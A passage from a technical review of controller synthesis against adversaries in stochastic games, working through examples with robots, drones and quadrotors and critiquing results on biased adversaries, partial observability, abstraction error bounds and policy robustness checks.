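| Visit the ECE lab, then the classroom, avoiding the obstacle | 20 |
| After the CPS lab, visit the ECE lounge | 10 |

Under a policy that ignores the adversary, the robot tries to complete all four tasks, worth 100 in total. It enters the ECE lab, where the adversary traps it, and completes only the last task, worth 10. Under the robust policy, the robot stays out of the ECE lab and completes the second and fourth tasks, worth 30 in total. The 10 and 30 each come from one illustrated path, so they are not average rewards.

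The advantage comes almost entirely from avoiding one region that the adversary controls completely. A planner could learn to avoid that region without modeling a biased adversary or solving a mixed-integer program. The study does not compare its method with ordinary zero-sum value iteration, which would solve the problem at $\alpha=0$.

The blocked lab also violates an assumption of the theory. Niu and colleagues consider only "proper" policies, under which the robot always has some chance of reaching a point where every task is settled, whatever the adversary does. A robot trapped in the ECE lab with unfinished tasks has no such chance, so this game has no proper policies. The equation for the trapped robot's value reduces to the value equaling itself, so the algorithm never changes the number it starts with. The results can still be right if that number is zero, the correct value.

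The task formulas also contain a small error. Niu and colleagues say that a robot can complete each task in a finite number of steps, but "never enter the obstacle" can't be confirmed until the robot stops moving for good. Requiring the robot to avoid the obstacle only until it has made the last visit the task requires would fix this.

### When the adversary knows more than the planner assumed

Niu and colleagues also vary $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and find that the controller's reward rises as the adversary's view of the policy becomes less accurate. The planner always knows the adversary's true bias in this test, so the results don't show how a policy designed for a biased adversary performs against an unbiased one.

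The drone in the earlier example sends a command on channel A with probability $p$ and otherwise on channel B. The command arrives with probability $0.6(1-p)$ if the adversary jams A and $0.9p$ if it jams B. The max-min policy, $p=0.4$, guarantees an arrival probability of at least 0.36.

A biased adversary believes that the probability is $\tilde p=0.5\alpha+(1-\alpha)p$, and jams A if $\tilde p$ is above 0.4. The controller can exploit this by using A less often, while keeping $\tilde p$ just high enough that the adversary goes on jamming it. The best choice is

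$$p=\frac{0.4-0.5\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

for $\alpha$ up to 0.8, and $p=0$ above that.

| Assumed bias α | Probability of using A | Success if the adversary has this bias | Success if it has no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The more the controller relies on the adversary's bias, the less it earns if the bias isn't there. In every zero-sum game, the value lies between what the tuned policy earns against the biased adversary and what it earns against an unbiased one, just as it does for a policy tuned to random wind. In some games, the tuned policy still earns the value of the game against an unbiased adversary. In the two-room example, that adversary would push the robot right, where it earns 5, the value of the game.

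A small error in $\alpha$ can reduce the controller's chance of success as much as a large one. If the controller assumes $\alpha=0.5$ and uses A with probability 0.3, the adversary is at the threshold for switching from jamming A to jamming B. If the true bias is 0.51, the adversary still jams A, and the command arrives with probability 0.42. At 0.49 it jams B, and the probability drops to 0.27. Vorobeychik and Singh note that such jumps are common near strong Stackelberg equilibria, because the controller's best policy often leaves the adversary indifferent between several replies.

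The bias is also likely to shrink, since Niu and colleagues expect adversaries to correct their estimates slowly as they observe more. A controller that must operate under observation for months should therefore plan for $\alpha=0$, unless it can detect the adversary's switch to channel B and change its policy.

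## Hidden states, wrong models and stronger attackers

A controller's guarantee against the worst-case adversary assumes that the controller observes the current state, that its transition probabilities are correct, and that its model includes everything the adversary can do. If any of these assumptions is false, the controller may fall short of the guarantee even though the computation was correct.

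### When the controller can't see the state

Suppose an adversary pushes a robot into one of two rooms, each with two doors. The left door is the exit in room 1, the right door is the exit in room 2, and the other door in each room leads to a pit. A robot that knows which room it is in always gets out. If it relies on a single reading from a sensor that identifies the room correctly 80% of the time, it gets out with probability 0.8 from either room.

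Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications*, model problems with hidden states as partially observable stochastic games. These games add a set of possible observations for each player and the probability $O_C(o\mid s)$ that the controller observes $o$ in state $s$, with a similar function $O_A$ for the adversary. The controller's policy can depend on its observations but not on the state. The adversary also relies on its own observations, but it knows the controller's policy.

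When states are hidden, past observations can be useful, so the controller may need memory. Ramasubramanian and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best policy for parity objectives is undecidable in this setting, so no algorithm can solve every case. They therefore give each player a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of memory states. When the controller is in memory state $g$ and observes $o$, it moves to memory state $g'$ and sends input $u$ with probability $\mu(g',u\mid g,o)$.

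In the two-room example, memory can improve the robot's chance of getting out. Suppose the robot can wait and take more readings, each with an independent 20% chance of error, and acts once one room has $k$ more readings than the other. It then gets out with probability $4^k/(4^k+1)$, and tracking this difference takes $2k-1$ memory states.

| Lead before acting | Memory states | Probability of getting out |
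|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.985 |

More memory brings the probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. If the sensor always made the same mistake in the same room, repeated readings would add no information.

### Value iteration with a fixed amount of memory

Fixing both finite-state controllers turns the game into a Markov chain. Each state of the chain combines the game state $s$, the task automaton's state $q$ and the two controllers' memory states. A finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The probability of completing the task therefore equals the probability of reaching such a set that also satisfies the automaton's condition.

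The planner first needs a pair of machines with some chance of success. Ramasubramanian and colleagues search for one by allowing every transition and then deleting those that could lead somewhere bad. The search takes polynomial time but can miss solutions. In their six-cell example, it may find nothing with little memory, even though a policy exists that reaches the target with probability 1 from every safe cell. *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints*, an earlier conference paper by Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues (2019), included a similar search but no value iteration.

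The 2020 article adds value iteration for fixed memory sizes. It sets $V=1$ in the successful sets and 0 elsewhere, then repeats

$$V(s,q,g_C,g_A)\leftarrow\max_{\hat\mu}\min_{\hat\tau}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',q',g_C',g_A')\big],$$

where $\hat\mu(g',u\mid g,s)=\sum_o O_C(o\mid s)\,\mu(g',u\mid g,o)$ is the controller's behavior in state $s$, averaged over what it might observe there, and $\hat\tau$ is the same for the adversary. The estimates converge, and Ramasubramanian and colleagues state that the limit is the best worst-case probability for machines of the given sizes.

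The proof doesn't establish this, because the update chooses $\hat\mu$ separately in each hidden state, as if the controller could see it. In the example with the two rooms, it picks the left door in room 1 and the right door in room 2, and so reports a value of 1. Ramasubramanian and colleagues then recover $\mu$ from $\hat\mu$ by solving linear equations. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of going left after the readings "room 1" and "room 2", the equations are

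$$0.8a+0.2b=1,\qquad 0.2a+0.8b=0.$$

The solution is $a=4/3$ and $b=-1/3$, which are not probabilities. No policy that acts on one reading can guarantee more than 0.8. The update also lets the adversary act as if it saw the state, which lowers the computed value. In general, then, the computed value may be too high or too low.

A planner can still get a lower bound for any finite-state controller by fixing the controller and solving the adversary's MDP, whose states are the triples $(s,q,g_C)$. The adversary in this MDP sees everything, so the bound holds for adversaries with any sensors and any amount of memory. For the robot that waits for a lead of two, the bound is 0.941.

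### A grid with a poor sensor

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested their method on a grid of five columns and four rows. The robot has to visit a target in the corner opposite its start repeatedly without hitting an obstacle. Its intended move succeeds with probability 0.8, or 0.6 under attack. The sensor always reports "correct" at the target or an obstacle. In every other cell, it reports "correct" with probability 0.8 and "wrong" with probability 0.2. As described, these signals don't help the controller tell these other cells apart.

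The table gives the reported probabilities of success. The ordinary policy ignores the adversary. The adversary has one memory state except in the last column, where it has two.

| Controller's memory states | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, attack | Robust policy, attack | Robust policy, stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
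| 3 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The robust policy recovers about half of the success probability that the ordinary policy loses under attack. Increasing the robust policy's memory from one state to four raises its probability of success by only 0.04, while giving the adversary a second memory state lowers it by 0.08 to 0.10. The method assumes that the controller knows how much memory the adversary has, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary with more memory than assumed.

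The robust policy's figures are averages over 100 trials, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.12. Ramasubramanian and colleagues suggest that some trials stopped too early. The update can't explain the gain from memory, because it is computed as if the controller saw the state, which would leave almost no use for memory. The gain must come from the successful sets the algorithm starts with or from the early stopping.

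The method can also add memory to the controller. For each memory state, a linear program searches for new probabilities that raise its value in every hidden state, whatever the adversary does. When no memory state can be improved this way, the method uses the controller's belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. It computes which beliefs could arise one step later and adds a memory state wherever doing so would raise the value. The result may be only a local optimum. The controller also can't track its exact belief during play, because the belief depends on overrides it didn't see.

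### Probabilities estimated from samples

Even a controller that observes the full state needs accurate transition probabilities. Niu and Clark estimate theirs by simulating one step from sampled positions in each region, a method they call a heuristic. These estimates can be wrong for two reasons, and taking more samples corrects only one of them.

The first source of error is chance variation in the samples. About 26,500 samples are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.01 of the region's true average with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random samples.

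The second error comes from treating a whole region as one state. Suppose a region is one metre wide and the drone moves 0.3 metres to the right at every step. If the sampled positions are spread evenly, 30% of them lead out of the region, so the finite game gives the drone a 0.3 probability of leaving at each step. But a real drone that enters at the left edge always leaves on the fourth step.

| Steps | Probability of having left, finite game | Probability of having left, real drone |
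|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1 |

The estimate of 0.3 is the exact average over the region, so more samples would not improve it. The finite game errs in both directions, so its results are not safe lower or upper bounds. An adversary who knows the drone's exact position could also time its pushes in ways the finite game can't represent.

### Abstractions with a proved error

Zhong and colleagues build a finite game that comes with a proof of how closely it follows the original equations. The proof pairs each real state $x$ with nearby model states $\hat x$ and shows three things:

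- Whenever two states are paired, their outputs, such as the drone's position, differ by at most $\epsilon$.
- For every input that the model's controller might choose, the real controller has a matching input. Whatever the real adversary then does, the model's adversary has a matching reply, and the next two states are again a pair with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- Every real starting state has a partner in the model.

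The real controller runs the model alongside the machine. At each step, it looks up the model's input and adds a correction that steers the machine back towards the model.

Both errors enter the value iteration. Let $q$ be the state of the task automaton, and let $V_n(\hat x,q)$ be the guaranteed probability of completing the task within $n$ more steps. It is 1 once the task is complete. Otherwise it starts at zero and follows

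$$V_{n+1}(\hat x,q)=(1-\delta)\,\max_{\hat u}\min_{\hat a}\sum_{\hat x'}\hat T(\hat x'\mid\hat x,\hat u,\hat a)\,\min_{q'}V_n(\hat x',q').$$

Here $\hat T$ gives the finite game's transition probabilities, and $\hat u$ and $\hat a$ are the two players' inputs. The last minimum is taken over every automaton state $q'$ that some output within $\epsilon$ of the model's output could produce. The model therefore has to complete the task with a margin of $\epsilon$, and each step multiplies the probability bound by $1-\delta$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the real machine completes the task within $H$ steps with probability at least $V_H$, whatever the adversary does.

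The factor $1-\delta$ matters most in long tasks. If a machine has to stay safe for $H$ steps, the guarantee can't exceed $(1-\delta)^H$. With $\delta=0.001$, this limit is 98.0% for 20 steps and 30% for 1,200. Zhong and colleagues report a guarantee of 99.90% for an example with $\delta=0.001$ and 20 steps, which is above the 98.0% maximum under their own formula.

In the main test, a quadrotor follows a ground vehicle whose acceleration the adversary controls. The model and the quadrotor's equations share the same random noise, so the noise can't make them diverge, and $\delta$ could be set to 0. The margin was $\epsilon=0.29$ metres, so the model has to stay within about 0.41 metres of the vehicle to keep the quadrotor within 0.7 metres. The guaranteed probability of the quadrotor staying within 0.7 metres for a full minute (1,200 steps) was 99.26%. For getting within half a metre in five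 seconds, it was 94.77%.

The quadrotor succeeded in all 100,000 simulated runs of each task. However, the vehicle's accelerations were random, so the runs don't show how the quadrotor would do against the worst adversary.

An older method bounds the error in the probability in proportion to the size of the grid cells. With the same cells, its bound for the one-minute task was 35,860, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Cells small enough for a useful bound would have required about $2\times10^{19}$ gigabytes of memory. The older method's controllers also succeeded in every simulated run of the two tasks on which Zhong and colleagues tried them, so the new method's advantage is in what it can prove.

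The new method requires the controller to identify what the adversary did at the previous step so that it can update the model. The controller can measure a vehicle's acceleration, but it may never detect that someone changed a command on the radio link. The proof also connects the finite game only to the quadrotor's equations, so the guarantee may not hold if the real quadrotor is heavier than those equations specify.

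### A bound for small errors in every probability

Suppose a planner knows that some of its transition probabilities are slightly wrong but doesn't know which ones. For every state and pair of actions, let the true probability of any set of next states differ from the model's by at most $\eta$. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Fix the controller's policy $\mu$. Let $w$ be its worst-case reward in the model and $\tilde w$ its worst-case reward in the real system, and let $F_\mu$ and $\tilde F_\mu$ be the corresponding updates, in which only the adversary optimises. Replacing the model's probabilities with the true ones moves at most $\eta$ of probability from some next states to others, whose values in the model differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. A single update of $w$ therefore changes by at most $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Since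 $\tilde F_\mu$ is a contraction,

$$\begin{aligned}\lVert\tilde w-w\rVert&\le\lVert\tilde F_\mu\tilde w-\tilde F_\mu w\rVert+\lVert\tilde F_\mu w-F_\mu w\rVert\\&\le\gamma\lVert\tilde w-w\rVert+\frac{\gamma\eta}{1-\gamma},\end{aligned}$$

and so

$$\lVert\tilde w-w\rVert\le\frac{\gamma\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound is $0.009/0.01=0.9$, and the highest possible total is 10. A policy that guarantees 8 in the model therefore guarantees at least 7.1 in the real system. By the same argument, the value of the game differs by at most 0.9 between the model and the real system, so a policy that is optimal in the model falls at most 1.8 short of the best guarantee in the real system.

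The actual loss can come close to the bound. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the model leaves out a 1% chance per step that the robot breaks down permanently. The model predicts a total of 10, but the true total is $1/(1-0.9\times0.99)=9.17$, a loss of 0.83.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound rises to 99 on a scale of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. The robot that may break down would then lose 49.7, about half of its total.

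For tasks with no discount and no time limit, a tiny modelling error can ruin the guarantee. The robot at the jammed door gets through with probability 0.001 per attempt, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. If each attempt also has an unmodelled 0.01 probability of wrecking the robot, its probability of success falls to $0.001/0.011$, or about 0.09. With a model error of $\eta$ per step, a time limit of $H$ steps caps the loss in success probability at $1-(1-\eta)^H$, which is about 18% for 20 steps and $\eta=0.01$.

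A planner that knows $\eta$ in advance can let the adversary choose the transition probabilities within the margin of error, as in a robust MDP, and compute the best policy for that game. This can give a better result than subtracting the bound afterwards.

### An attack that the model leaves out

Giving the adversary an extra action can do far more damage than a small error in the probabilities. In the earlier drone example, the max-min policy takes the long route over open ground, which guarantees success with probability 0.8, instead of the short route past a mast, which guarantees only 0.5.

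Suppose the adversary also has a transmitter on the open ground that can block every command there, including the command to land. The drone hovers until its battery is empty, so the policy's guarantee falls from 0.8 to 0. If the transmitter doesn't reach the mast, the short route still guarantees 0.5, so the computed policy is the wrong choice even though it is exactly optimal in the model. The bound for small errors doesn't help, because blocking can change a transition's probability from 1 to 0.

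Oakley and colleagues describe a similar gap in a protocol for sending radio messages. In the model, an attacker can only make the sender wait longer. But an attacker who controls a receiver can also send false acknowledgments, which make the sender move on without sending the message. A model built from observations of normal operation would not include that transition.

### Checking a finished policy

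Oakley and colleagues study how to test a policy after someone has chosen it. They consider pure stationary policies, so fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain $\mathcal C$. The analyst then specifies a set of altered chains that an attacker could produce, for example by changing each transition probability out of certain cells by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy is robust with tolerance $\delta$ if, for every altered chain $\mathcal C'$ in the set,

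$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal C'}(\text{success})\ge\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal C}(\text{success})-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss the designer is willing to accept. The analyst can also ask for the largest possible loss and the attack that causes it.

Verifying a fixed policy requires computing only a minimum, whereas synthesis also requires a maximum over policies. The analyst can ignore transitions for inputs that the policy never sends, so a chain with $n$ states has only $n$ rows of probabilities. The result applies only to that policy and doesn't show whether another would do better.

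Oakley and colleagues search for the worst attack with a numerical optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the altered probabilities. They either recompute the probability of success at every step or use a formula worked out in advance. On a 25-cell grid with five vulnerable transitions, the formula was faster, taking 0.13 seconds compared with 0.35 for recomputing. With ten transitions, the formula took 125 seconds and recomputing took 2.4. With 20, the formula ran out of time. Recomputing handled 225 cells and 20 transitions in under five minutes.

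The optimiser makes local improvements and the problem is generally not convex, so it may miss the worst attack. Any attack it finds proves that the policy is vulnerable, but the policy may still be unsafe if it finds none. When the limits apply to each probability separately and the task is to reach a target with no time limit, the analyst can compute the exact worst case by letting an adversary choose each state's probabilities and solving the resulting MDP.

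In the experiments, the damage depended heavily on which attacks were possible. On a 25-cell grid, an attacker who controlled a fifth of the cells and could add new transitions reduced the probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps from over 95% to nearly 0, with $\varepsilon=0.3$. An attacker who controlled 12% of the cells and could only change existing transitions reduced it to just 85%. Because the attackers also controlled different shares of the cells, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new transitions. Oakley and colleagues also found that attackers who can add transitions do more damage in comparable settings.

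A designer can use the same analysis to decide what to protect first. In a protocol that lets a new computer choose an unused network address, the computer waits ten time steps for a warning that its address is already taken. Attacks that made a warning less likely did more damage in the first five steps than in the last five. On a nine-cell grid, attacking a cell near the hazard lowered the probability of success under every threat model, whereas attacking the starting cell mattered mainly when the attacker could add transitions.

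An analyst can test a policy against more attacks than the planner included in its game. If the analyst added the transmitter to the set of attacks for the drone on the long route, the analyst would find a guaranteed probability of 0. But the planner would have to add blocking to the game and solve it again to learn that the short route still guarantees 0.5.
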